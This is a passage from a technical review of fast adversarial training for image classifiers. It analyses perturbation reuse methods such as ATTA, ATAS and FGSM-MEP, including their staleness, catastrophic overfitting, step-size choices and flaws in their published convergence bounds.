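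Misaligned reuse still produced some robustness. Its robust accuracy of 42.55% is close to the 41.38% that the same network reached with fresh PGD-3 attacks, which take twice as many gradient passes. The comparison lacks a fresh one-step attack with ATTA-1's step size of 0.015, which would separate the effect of the old perturbation from that of the step size.

The ablation seems to conflict with a result from Jia and colleagues, who found that starting from an unrelated image's perturbation worked almost as well as starting from the image's own. Without the extra smoothness term in their training loss, the two starts gave 45.77% and 45.97% accuracy under PGD-50. Step size may explain much of the difference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, ran Jia's methods with a step of 8/255, the whole budget. One such step brings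 even a perturbation at the wrong bound back to zero, so no pixel's perturbation can end up with the wrong sign. ATTA-1's step of 0.015 is about half the budget, so a perturbation that starts at the wrong bound keeps the wrong sign. If this explanation is right, alignment matters most for methods that take short steps. But the two experiments also differ in network size, number of epochs and test attack.

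Even with inverse augmentation, the attack updates some pixels of a stored perturbation less often than others. The central 24 × 24 pixels of an image fall inside all 81 possible crop windows, but a corner pixel falls inside only 25. Over ten epochs, the attack therefore refines a central pixel ten times and a corner pixel about three times, and the corner's value goes stale between updates. This probably does little harm, because corners seldom contain much of the object.

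The method also depends on being able to undo the augmentation. Zheng and colleagues note that most augmentations in adversarial training are linear and easy to invert. Flips and crops can be reversed exactly, but rotating by a few degrees blends neighbouring pixels, so a perturbation would gradually blur over several rotations.

### The weights change, fastest at the start

Alignment doesn't correct for changes in the model. Zheng and colleagues argue that the weights change so drastically early in training that perturbations from the first epochs are of little use later. ATTA therefore periodically discards every stored perturbation and starts again from the clean image plus a little random noise. It does this every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST.

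A reset weakens the attack somewhat. With a step of 0.015, a pixel that restarts from zero is at half the budget after one epoch and close to the bound after two, so the attack is clearly weakened in roughly one epoch in ten. Resetting every ten epochs would weaken the attack much more on MNIST, where the budget is 0.3 and the step is 0.01. A one-step perturbation needs 30 epochs to reach the bound there, so it would never get beyond a third of the budget.

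ATTA's pseudocode resets the stored perturbations whenever the epoch number is a multiple of the reset period, which over 40 epochs means epochs 10, 20, 30 and 40. The last epoch therefore trains on the weakest perturbations. The damage should be small because the learning rate is only 0.001 by then, but the final reset may be why the example command in Zheng and colleagues' released code loads the checkpoint from epoch 38.

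There is little evidence for choosing ten epochs as the reset period. Zheng and colleagues report no runs with other periods. Their accumulation experiment shows that ten epochs is long enough to build a strong perturbation on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't suggest that twenty would be worse, and resetting only makes sense if long chains do become less effective. The transfer measurements don't settle the question either. If transfer fell by 2.4% per epoch, the most those figures allow, a perturbation would keep at least 79% of its effect after ten epochs without any refinement, and ATTA refines it every epoch.

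ATTA-1 did not need resets on MNIST, where it reached 96.31% accuracy under PGD-40 after 60 epochs, compared with 96.21% for training on fresh PGD-40 attacks. But the MNIST runs also used no augmentation and a much smaller network, so they offer little guidance for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the third of the four resets comes at epoch 30, just before the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and the weights begin to settle. A single reset at that point might work as well as four, but Zheng and colleagues did not try it.

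Huang and colleagues, whose ATAS method uses ATTA's resets but gives each image its own step size, tracked the size of the input gradient for groups of training images. It stayed fairly steady through training, apart from sudden jumps that they attribute to the resets. The gradient at an old perturbation therefore differs noticeably from the gradient near the clean image. This difference matters for ATAS because it computes an image's step size from a running average of its past gradients. The average gives half its weight to the newest value, so it adapts to a reset within a few epochs.

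Gradual forgetting is an alternative to a reset. FGSM-MEP, the strongest method in Jia and colleagues' 2022 paper, keeps a running total g of gradient signs for each pixel. In each epoch it multiplies the old total by 0.3, adds the current sign, and moves the stored perturbation in the direction of the total's sign:

$$g_{t+1} = 0.3\, g_t + \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L), \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\left[\eta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right]$$

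Here η is the starting point for the next epoch. Old gradients fade too quickly to matter. Together they contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43, while the current sign contributes 1, so the total always has the sign of the current gradient unless that gradient is exactly zero. As written, FGSM-MEP is therefore identical to plain one-step reuse, which Jia and colleagues call FGSM-EP. Yet they report 49.00% accuracy under AutoAttack for FGSM-MEP and 47.94% for FGSM-EP. The difference must come from chance or from something in the code that the formulas leave out. Wang and colleagues mention that FGSM-MEP periodically resets its momentum. If the code clears the stored perturbations at the same time, resetting could explain part of the gap.

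A follow-up paper, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), weights each past gradient by the quality of the adversarial example it came from, so perturbations that failed to fool the model count for less. This addresses staleness more directly than a fixed schedule because the weights depend on how well the old perturbations work.

Wang and colleagues raise a different concern, that continued accumulation moves the training examples ever further from the clean images and may reduce clean accuracy, even with periodic resets. Clipping limits this distance, so once most pixels are at the bound, which takes only a few epochs on CIFAR-10, the examples can't move much further. Training with stronger attacks also normally reduces clean accuracy somewhat, so a drop doesn't by itself show that the perturbations are stale.

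### The attack's target changes

In ordinary adversarial training, the attack raises the loss against the correct label, which never changes. The TRADES attack instead makes the model's output on the perturbed image differ as much as possible from its output on the clean one:

$$\text{TRADES: } \max_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)) \qquad \text{label: } \max_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

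During a fresh attack, f(x) stays fixed across all the steps because the weights don't change. With reuse, the steps are an epoch apart, and f(x) changes between them because the weights and the crop change. The earlier steps therefore moved the model's output on the perturbed input away from an old value of f(x).

Zheng and colleagues therefore use the label in ATTA's attack even when the model trains with the TRADES loss. With ATTA-1, switching the attack from the TRADES loss to the label raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.08% to 54.50% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.95% to 85.04%. The paper that introduced TRADES had found the opposite for fresh attacks, which gave better robustness when they used the loss that compares two outputs. One would expect this reversal if the moving target makes stored perturbations go stale faster.

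A gap of 2.4 points is probably larger than the noise between runs. When Pan and Yao trained each of their methods with three random seeds, the standard deviation under PGD-20 was below 0.4 points for most methods, but above 5 points for two unstable ones. Staleness could explain the gap, but so could the type of attack used in training. PGD-20 normally maximizes the loss against the label, so a model trained on label attacks has already been trained on something close to the test.

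The TRADES loss also gives a poor first step after a reset. The difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images has its minimum of zero at δ = 0, so the gradient there is also zero. Near the clean image, the gradient's direction depends heavily on the random noise in the starting point. A multi-step attack soon leaves this region, but ATTA-1 takes only one step before the model trains on the result. Measuring the transfer ratio between checkpoints for both losses would show how much of the 2.4 points comes from staleness.

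### The perturbation lags behind the gradient

Even with the image aligned and the label fixed, a small step can take several epochs to correct an outdated perturbation. With ATTA-1 on CIFAR-10, a pixel at one bound whose gradient changes sign needs three epochs to cross zero and five to reach the other bound. In other settings the delay depends on the distance a pixel can travel in one epoch:

| Setting | Budget | Steps × step size per epoch | Epochs to cross zero | Epochs to reach the opposite bound |
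|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ATTA-1 | 0.031 | 1 × 0.015 | 3 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, ATTA-1 as run by Huang and colleagues | 8/255 | 1 × 4/255 | 3 (exactly zero after 2) | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, ATTA-3 | 0.031 | 3 × 0.010 | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, ATTA-10 | 0.031 | 10 × 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST, ATTA-1 | 0.3 | 1 × 0.01 | 31 (exactly zero after 30) | 60 |

ATTA-10 has no lag beyond the current epoch because its ten steps can cross the whole perturbation budget. With ATTA-1 on MNIST, a pixel whose perturbation has the wrong sign may never recover. A perturbation that starts at zero reaches the bound in epoch 30 at the earliest, and if its gradient then changes sign for good, it only returns to zero when training ends at epoch 60. ATTA-1 still matched PGD-40 training on MNIST, so few of the gradient signs that matter can have changed late in the run.

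A reset also fixes lag, because a pixel that restarts from zero moves to the correct side in one step, but it discards the progress of pixels that were already in the right place. On CIFAR-10, if every pixel is at one bound or the other and no gradient sign changes again, a pixel that starts at the wrong bound falls short of the correct bound by 0.047 in the first epoch, then by 0.032, 0.017 and 0.002, for a total of 0.098. A pixel that restarts from zero falls short by 0.016 and then 0.001, for a total of 0.017. If all pixels affect the loss equally, a reset is better when more than about 17% of pixels (0.017/0.098) are at the wrong bound.

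Yang and colleagues found sign-change rates of 3% to 23% for film reviews, which fall on both sides of that threshold. However, these rates come from text and describe changes over one epoch, while wrong signs can build up over several.

The 17% threshold is probably too low, because the pixels whose gradients change sign are usually not the important ones. A gradient that changes gradually passes through zero, so it is small just after its sign changes, and a misplaced perturbation value there has little effect. By the time the gradient is large again, the perturbation has often caught up. The lag matters most when the weights make large jumps, as they can at a learning rate of 0.1, because a gradient may then go from strongly positive to strongly negative within one epoch. This is another reason to expect resets to help early in training and to do little after the learning rate has dropped.

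### What researchers have not measured

No published study seems to have measured how the transfer ratio changes over a whole training run, or how it depends on the learning rate. Zheng and colleagues measured it for only one target checkpoint on each dataset. Repeating the measurement at every epoch would show whether early perturbations are useless later, and how soon after a drop in the learning rate new perturbations become worth keeping. Huang and colleagues tried a stepwise and a cyclic learning-rate schedule for each method, but they report only the better result and no measure of staleness.

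Strong augmentation is also untested. The CIFAR-10 experiments on ATTA use only flips and 4-pixel crops, as do all the methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark, including Jia and colleagues'. Some stronger augmentations have no obvious inverse. When two training images are blended, for instance, the attack produces a single perturbation for the blend, and it's unclear how much of it to store with each image. Each image will probably have a different partner in the next epoch, so even a sensible division would leave it with values computed partly for its old partner.

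## Step size, collapse and convergence when one step is used

A longer refinement step would remove most of the lag in stored perturbations, because a pixel's perturbation with the wrong sign could change sign within one epoch. But long single steps also cause catastrophic overfitting, and starting from a stored perturbation doesn't eliminate that risk.

### How one-step reuse collapses

ATTA-1 takes one step per epoch on each example, so, like FGSM, it relies on a single gradient over the whole step length α. If the loss curves within that distance, training can lower the loss at the end of the step while a peak grows in the middle. The next refinement could correct for this, but it comes an epoch later. In a run of plain FGSM training with checkpoints every 25 batches, Pan found that robustness collapsed within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In that time, a reuse method would refine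 only about a fifth of its stored perturbations, each of them once.

The stored perturbations do offer some protection if the step is short. Suppose a pixel's perturbation sits at the correct bound, +ε, and a misleading gradient then pushes it the other way. After one step the pixel is at:

| Step size α | Perturbation after one misleading step |
|---|---|
| 0.5ε | +0.5ε |
| ε | 0 |
| 1.5ε | −0.5ε |
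| 2ε | −ε |

With a step of ε/2, the model still trains on a perturbation that mostly reflects older, reliable gradients. A step of 2ε entirely replaces the old perturbation, so the attack becomes FGSM with the gradient computed at the previously perturbed input instead of the clean one.

The results of Huang and colleagues are consistent with this. With a step of 4/255, ATTA-1 did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255, whereas FGSM with a random start collapsed on the same ResNet-18 at the two larger budgets. ATTA-1 collapsed with a step of 8/255. It also collapsed on some subsets of the training data at a budget of 12/255 with steps of 15/255 and 18/255, which are 1.25 and 1.5 times the budget.

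A large budget can also cause collapse. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with Jia and colleagues' FGSM-MEP at a budget of 16/255, and all three runs collapsed. The final models scored 82.4% on clean images, 13.1% under PGD-10 and 0.0% under AutoAttack. In the plotted runs, FGSM-MEP collapsed in epoch 12 and FGSM with a random start in epoch 13, so accumulating perturbations did not delay the collapse.

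After the collapse, the models classified training images that carried only the starting perturbation about as accurately as clean images, so the stored perturbations had become nearly harmless. Vivek and colleagues' experiment was more encouraging, since perturbations from early FGSM checkpoints still fooled the later model, but those perturbations were frozen. A reuse method keeps updating its stored perturbations, and if the step size equals the perturbation budget, one or two epochs of misleading gradients are enough to overwrite them.

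Zhao and colleagues explain collapse by comparing it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can contain a pattern typical of the class, and the model can learn to predict the label from that pattern. To test this, they added a penalty that discourages the model from producing perturbations close to the running average for their class. With the penalty, FGSM-MEP finished at 22.2% accuracy under AutoAttack in a setting where it had otherwise fallen to 0.1%. If they are right, stored perturbations add some risk of collapse, because they accumulate label-dependent steps over many epochs and could preserve a class pattern. The nearly identical collapse epochs suggest that this added risk is small.

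Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) give a different account in *SORA*, calling the failure epsilon overfitting. They attacked a collapsed model with FGSM perturbations of many sizes, and its accuracy dropped sharply at some sizes, such as 2/255, but stayed high at others, such as 6/255. They blame attacks whose size is fixed, large and much the same every time. One-step reuse has some of this sameness. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 4/255, once a pixel's perturbation reaches a bound, it can then take only the values −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 (over 255), and it stays at the bound if the gradient is steady.

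SORA's own ablation gives little support for varying the step size, and shows that choosing a suitable size mattered far more. The method estimates the curvature of the loss, uses it to set a maximum step, and draws each pixel's step at random below that maximum. On PathMNIST, a set of pathology images, removing the random draw lowered PGD-10 accuracy only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the curvature-based maximum lowered it to 17.2%.

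Teymourian and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the cosine between the input gradient that the attack uses and the input gradient at the finished adversarial example. It takes little extra computation because the weight update already computes nearly all of the second gradient. In their FGSM run, this cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. ATTA-1 could use the same signal, but it would probably be less sensitive there. When most pixels are already at the bound the step pushes them toward, clipping cancels most of the step. Both gradients are then taken at almost the same point and will be similar even if the loss surface is strongly curved elsewhere.

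In Pan's explanation, training has almost no gradient that would lead the model back to robust weights. Pan measured the model along a straight line from a running average of its weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness to PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77%. The same would presumably hold with stored perturbations, if the model has learned to handle them as well as it handles the single-step attack.

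Pan also warns about penalties that compare the model's output at the adversarial example with its output at the attack's starting point. In his runs, such a penalty led the model to flatten the loss along the direction the attack uses and destroyed robustness, so he compares with the output at the clean image instead. Jia and colleagues' methods use the kind of penalty Pan warns about, with starting points taken from past perturbations, and they train well at 8/255. Pan's starting points were fresh and random, so the danger may depend on the starting point. His base method needs a third forward pass per batch for the clean image, which offsets part of the compute saved by a one-step attack.

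### Images with large gradients collapse first

Huang and colleagues asked whether some training images are more likely than others to trigger a collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs using FGSM with a random start, a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255. This run did not collapse. For each image, they measured the L2 norm of the input gradient at the random starting point and averaged it over the epochs. They sorted the images by this average and split them into ten equal groups. Each class made up between 9.0% and 10.9% of every group, so the groups did not simply separate easy classes from hard ones.

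They next trained a new network with a step size of 14/255 to provoke a collapse, and plotted the loss around the images. The loss surface distorted first around the tenth of images with the largest gradients, where the loss came to peak in the middle of the perturbation budget. The surface around the tenth with the smallest gradients was much less distorted.

The most direct test was to train separate networks on only the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest gradients, or on the same shares with the largest. Every network received the same number of weight updates and was evaluated by its PGD-10 accuracy on the whole training set. At a step of 10/255, no network collapsed. As the step grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. The pattern was the same with ATTA. At a budget of 12/255 and steps of 15/255 and 18/255, accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all three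 large-gradient subsets and for none of the small-gradient subsets.

Repetition can't explain the difference between the large-gradient and small-gradient subsets. Training on a fifth of the data for the same number of updates shows each image five times as often, which might encourage overfitting, but this applied equally to both kinds of subset. The experiment leaves open whether gradient size causes the difference or is a marker of something else, such as difficulty. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in the right answer, so images with large gradients will often be ones the model is unsure about.

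Grouping images by the model's confidence gives a similar result. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, split each batch into four groups by confidence and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training stayed stable when the high-confidence group got the larger budget, but tended to collapse when the low-confidence group did, whose images the model mostly misclassified. They then gave each image its own budget between 4/255 and 12/255, with the smallest budgets for the images the model was least confident about.

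Pan found that about 16% of the initially robust validation images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images tended to have had the smallest margin between the correct class and the runner-up. Images lost their robustness in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48).

Teymourian and colleagues disagree that individual images matter much. They argue that collapse is sudden and affects every data point, so they use one maximum step size for the whole batch. The two views can be reconciled, because a collapse can begin with vulnerable images and still spread to all the others within a fraction of an epoch. The remaining dispute is whether shortening the step for the vulnerable images is enough to stop the collapse.

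### A step size for each image: ATAS

In ATAS (adversarial training with adaptive step size), Huang and colleagues give shorter steps to images with larger gradients. For image i in epoch j, the method loads the stored perturbation and computes the input gradient there:

$$g_i = \nabla_x L\left(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^{(j-1)}),\, y_i\right)$$

It then updates a running average of the squared gradient norm, sets the step size, refines the perturbation and trains on the result:

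$$v_i^{(j)} = \beta\, v_i^{(j-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\|g_i\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha_i^{(j)} = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i^{(j)}}}$$

$$\delta_i^{(j)} = \Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\left[\delta_i^{(j-1)} + \alpha_i^{(j)}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\right], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L\left(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^{(j)}),\, y_i\right)$$

The average v starts at zero, and the perturbations start as uniform noise within the budget. The attack already computes the gradient, so setting the step size adds no gradient passes and requires storing only one more number per image.

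Huang and colleagues set β = 0.5 and γ/c = 16/255, with c = 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet. The step reaches its maximum length, γ/c, when the gradient vanishes. At a budget of 8/255, this maximum is exactly long enough to cross from one bound to the other. When √v equals c, the step is half as long. At the same budget, varying γ/c between 12/255 and 20/255 changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.4 points.

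In the first epoch, v is only half of the squared gradient because it averages the squared gradient with an initial value of zero. The first steps are therefore somewhat too long. For an image with a constant gradient norm of 0.01, the step would start at 9.4/255 and settle towards 8/255. The Adam optimiser corrects for the same effect, but ATAS does not.

ATAS could in principle use a fresh random start. Huang and colleagues tried this on a large network, WRN-28-10. The adaptive step prevented collapse, even though its average of 10.8/255 was longer than the fixed 8/255 they compared it with. But a random start weakens the attack on precisely those images that receive short steps. If the start is uniform over the budget and the step is α, clipping leaves an average movement in the gradient's direction of α − α²/(4ε), for steps up to 2ε. A pixel whose random start lies further than α on the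 wrong side of zero also keeps the wrong sign. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 this gives:

| √v | Step size (×1/255) | Random start: average movement (×1/255) | Random start: pixels left with the wrong sign | Stored start from zero: reaches the bound in epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8.0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 6.0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 3.5 | 25% | 2 |
| 0.07 | 2 | 1.9 | 37.5% | 4 |

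With a random start, a step of 2/255 never produces an attack much stronger than a quarter of the 8/255 budget, however long training lasts. If the perturbation is stored between epochs, the same step reaches the bound in four epochs, provided the sign of the gradient stays the same. The step size then controls how fast the perturbation moves, but not how far it can go.

The length of the single step, rather than the size of the finished perturbation, seems to trigger collapse. Under ATAS, an image with a large gradient still ends up with a full-size perturbation after a few epochs, yet training stayed stable with an average step of 9.3/255, while ATTA collapsed at a fixed 8/255. Zhao and colleagues' confidence experiment can't separate these two explanations, because in their method the step grows with any budget above 8/255.

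### Reuse as ascent on one long vector

Huang and colleagues build a convergence theory on their block-coordinate view of reuse. With all n perturbations in one vector, δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), training becomes a single min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta}\; \phi(\theta,\delta), \qquad \phi(\theta,\delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L\left(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, the vector δ has 50,000 × 3,072 entries, or about 154 million. In the analysis, each training step updates only the block for one randomly chosen image. Standard gradient descent-ascent would update every entry at every step, which would require attacking the whole dataset for each weight update.

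The analysis bounds the regret, which adds up over T steps the gap between the loss under the worst perturbations for the current weights and the loss under the best weights for the current perturbations:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\max_{\delta}\phi(\theta_t,\delta) - \min_{\theta}\phi(\theta,\delta_t)\right]$$

If the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the perturbations, the average of the weights over training has a worst-case loss within R(T)/T of the best possible. If the regret R(T) grows like √T, this gap shrinks like 1/√T.

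The proofs need both of these assumptions, along with smoothness and bounded gradients. Let Gᵢ be the largest input gradient norm for image i, Ḡ the mean of these norms and G_rms their root mean square. Let d be the number of values per image, L_x the smoothness constant for the inputs, and D_θ and G_θ the bounds on the distance to the best weights and on the weight gradient. The bounds in the paper then become:

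$$R_{\text{ATTA}} \le G_\theta D_\theta\sqrt{T} + 2\epsilon\sqrt{dT}\; G_{\text{rms}} + \frac{2dL_x\epsilon^2}{n}$$

$$R_{\text{ATAS}} \le G_\theta D_\theta\sqrt{T} + 2\epsilon\sqrt{dT}\;\frac{\bar G}{(1-\beta)^{1/4}} + \frac{2dL_x\epsilon^2}{n^2\sqrt{1-\beta}}$$

The weight terms are identical and the last terms do not grow with T, so the comparison rests on the middle terms, which measure the attack. Dividing ATTA's by ATAS's gives

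$$\text{ratio} = (1-\beta)^{1/4}\,\frac{G_{\text{rms}}}{\bar G}$$

A ratio above 1 favours ATAS. Huang and colleagues print the factor the other way up, as 1/(1−β)^{1/4}, and conclude from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality that the ratio always exceeds 1. Their appendix supports the bounds and contradicts the printed ratio. For a step-size constant η, the attack part of ATAS's regret there is

$$\bar G\left[\frac{T\eta}{2\sqrt{1-\beta}} + \frac{2d\epsilon^2}{\eta}\right]$$

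With the best η, this becomes 2ε√(dT) Ḡ/(1−β)^{1/4}, so the factor (1−β)^{1/4} belongs in the denominator of ATAS's bound and in the numerator of the ratio. The bound needs this factor because the running average v can be as small as (1−β) times the newest squared gradient, which can make a step up to 1/√(1−β) times too long.

With β = 0.5 the correct factor is 0.84 and the printed one is 1.19. Ten images are enough to see the effect:

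| Gradient norms of ten images | Mean | Root mean square | Ratio from the bounds | Ratio as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten of 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| nine of 1, one of 3 | 1.2 | 1.34 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| nine of 1, one of 10 | 1.9 | 3.30 | 1.46 | 2.07 |

ATAS still has a better bound than ATTA when a few gradients are much larger than the rest, but ATTA's is better when the gradient norms are similar. At β = 0.5, the two bounds are equal when the standard deviation of the norms is about 64% of their mean.

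Real gradient norms on CIFAR-10 seem to be close to that point. For a ResNet-18, Huang and colleagues report ratios of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 at budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Their appendix defines this quantity both as the printed ratio and as the square of G_rms/Ḡ. Under either definition, the corrected ratio is about 0.99 at 8/255, between 1.03 and 1.06 at 12/255, and between 1.06 and 1.13 at 16/255. So the theory gives ATAS no advantage over ATTA at the usual budget of 8/255. Yet ATTA's final training loss was 3% higher than ATAS's at 8/255, 11% higher at 12/255 and 13% higher at 16/255. The simplest explanation is that ATAS benefits from avoiding the damage that long steps cause, which bounds for convex-concave problems don't describe.

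The proofs contain another error, which does not change the ratio but makes the attack terms of both bounds too small by a factor of √n, about 224 for CIFAR-10. Each step moves only one image's block, so the whole vector gets closer to its target by as much as that block does. The proof instead credits each step with 1/n of the whole vector's progress, as if every block had moved, and then adds up the steps as if only the actual moves had happened. The printed bounds also imply that, after one epoch, the attack's contribution to the error shrinks as the dataset grows, even though each perturbation has taken only one step. In the corrected bounds, that contribution depends on the number of epochs, as expected.

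Even a correct bound would apply to a somewhat different algorithm from the one used in practice. The analysed versions step along the gradient, while ATTA and ATAS use only its sign. The analysed ATAS also uses the largest value v has reached so far, so its steps never lengthen, whereas the practical version lets v fall. Huang and colleagues defend letting v fall by pointing to Adam, which can fail to converge in theory but works better in practice without the corresponding fix.

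### Guarantees for similar problems

Some other min-max problems also have a variable for each training example that persists across steps. The closest parallel is *two-way partial AUC* maximization, which trains a model to rank positive examples above negative ones. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Double Block-Coordinate for Two-way Partial AUC Maximization* (2025) gives each positive example its own variable on the maximizing side. Updating all of these variables at every step would require a computation for every positive example, so the method updates only a sampled block. ATTA refines only the perturbations in the current batch for the same reason. The method has versions for convex and non-convex losses.

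*Efficient Methods for Min-Max Optimization with Dual-Linear Coupling* (2025) also updates one block of the maximizing variable per step. Its proof explicitly addresses a difficulty that Huang and colleagues' proof does not. It defines a hypothetical vector, which the algorithm never computes, containing every block update that could have happened at a step, and keeps it separate from the vector the algorithm holds.

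Faster rates than 1/√T exist under stronger assumptions. *Optimal Epoch Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Methods for Min-Max Optimization* (2020) gives 1/√T as the established rate for general convex-concave problems, which matches the dependence on T in Huang and colleagues' bounds. A 2017 method by Zhang and Xiao, which keeps one variable per training example, converges much faster, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step. It requires strong convexity and concavity, and the term joining the two sides must be bilinear, meaning linear in each. *A Randomized Block-Coordinate Primal-Dual Method for Large-scale Stochastic Saddle Point Problems* (2019) lists earlier results that include rates of 1/K after K steps, again for convex-concave problems.

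These results are hard to apply to neural networks mainly because they require concavity in the per-example variable, and a network's loss is not concave in its input. No published guarantee appears to cover stored perturbations without this assumption. Non-convexity in the weights is a smaller obstacle, since some of this work allows for it.

In Huang and colleagues' proof for ATTA, the best step size shrinks as 1/√T, so longer training runs need shorter steps. In practice, ATTA-1 uses a fixed sign step throughout training, so it can keep overshooting even when the loss is perfectly concave.

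## Past perturbations as a starting point and as training data

ATAS keeps one-step training stable by shortening the step, whereas Jia and colleagues changed where the step starts. Their study of collapse led them to reuse old perturbations both as starting points and in the training loss, and the use in the loss turned out to matter more. Some later methods train directly on old adversarial examples.

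### Attack success drops when robustness collapses

Jia and colleagues also recorded the attack success rate, the share of training perturbations that fooled the current model, at each epoch of the CIFAR-10 runs where FGSM training collapsed and PGD-2 training did not. The rate dropped sharply just as robustness did, at epoch 20 for plain FGSM and epoch 74 for FGSM with a random start. In the PGD-2 run, some perturbations still fooled the model after 110 epochs. *Supplementary Material for "Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training"* reports the same drop for FGSM with a random start at epoch 26 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, the drop came at epoch 105, when the learning rate was also lowered for the last time.

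They conclude that training collapses because its adversarial examples get worse. The curves fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the drop in attack success were only a symptom, because a collapsed model by definition resists the single-step attack it trains on. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) has the same limitation. It sorts training examples into eleven bands by their loss and compares the number in each band across methods. The counts vary dramatically under FGSM with a random start, which collapsed, and follow a different pattern under one of Jia's methods, which did not.

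The PGD-2 result suggested that the remedy was to start FGSM from a point that is already adversarial, which is in effect what PGD-2 does with its first step. That step takes an extra gradient pass, making three per batch instead of two. Jia and colleagues proposed taking the starting point from earlier in training instead, which requires no new gradient.

### Three starting points

FGSM-BP starts from the perturbations of the previous batch. If b counts batches and x is the current batch of images, the attack is

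$$\delta_{b+1} = \Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\left[\delta_b + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_b),\,y)\right)\right]$$

Batches are random, so each image receives a perturbation computed for some unrelated image.

FGSM-EP starts each image's perturbation from the one computed in the previous epoch. The published algorithm is ATTA-1 without the periodic resets or the step that moves each perturbation value back to its own pixel after a random crop.

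FGSM-MEP keeps two arrays per image, a starting point η and the running total G of gradient signs, in which older signs fade by a factor μ each epoch. With s for the sign of the gradient at x + η, the model trains on

$$\delta^{(j+1)} = \Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\left[\eta^{(j)} + \alpha\, s\right]$$

while the next epoch starts from η moved in the direction of the sign of G. At the published setting, μ = 0.3, FGSM-MEP reduces to FGSM-EP. The same is true for every μ below 0.5, because the older signs add up to less than μ/(1 − μ), which is then less than 1. Jia and colleagues tried values of μ from 0.1 to 1 and found 0.3 best under every attack. According to the formulas, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are all the same method, so any differences among them must come from chance or from something the formulas leave out.

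### Tying two predictions together

The second part of the proposal is an extra term in the training loss, a regularizer. With δ_start for the starting point and δ for the finished perturbation, the weights minimize

$$L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\right) + \lambda\,\left\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{start}})\right\|_2^2$$

The added term penalizes the model when its outputs change between the beginning and the end of the attack step. This encourages the model to be smooth over the step, which matters because single-step attacks fail when the loss curves within it. TRADES also compares two outputs, but one of them is for the clean image, whereas here both images are perturbed. Jia and colleagues set λ to 10.

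The regularizer raised training time by 43%, from 51 to 73 minutes. This is close to the 50% that a third gradient pass would add. The regularizer needs roughly that extra pass because the weight update must also use the gradient of the output at the starting point. It therefore adds about as much computation as the stored start saves over PGD-2.

### Where the gain comes from

Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using each starting point, with and without the regularizer. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, and the clean accuracy of the best regularized checkpoint.

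| Starting point | No regularizer (best / last) | With regularizer (best / last) | Clean accuracy with regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.07% / 0.00% | 46.80% / 46.80% | 84.41% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 43.30% / 42.08% | 47.47% / 47.17% | 83.15% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 43.39% / 42.84% | 47.94% / 46.83% | 82.75% |
| Momentum (FGSM-MEP) | 43.99% / 43.26% | 49.00% / 49.00% | 81.72% |

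The regularizer adds 4.2 to 5.0 points to the three reused starts at their best checkpoints. With the regularizer, starting from the image's own last perturbation instead of random noise adds 1.1 points at the best checkpoint and 0.03 at the last, but lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points at the best checkpoint. Most of the robustness in the headline results therefore comes from the regularizer. It also prevented collapse without stored perturbations, since the regularized run with a random start finished at its best score.

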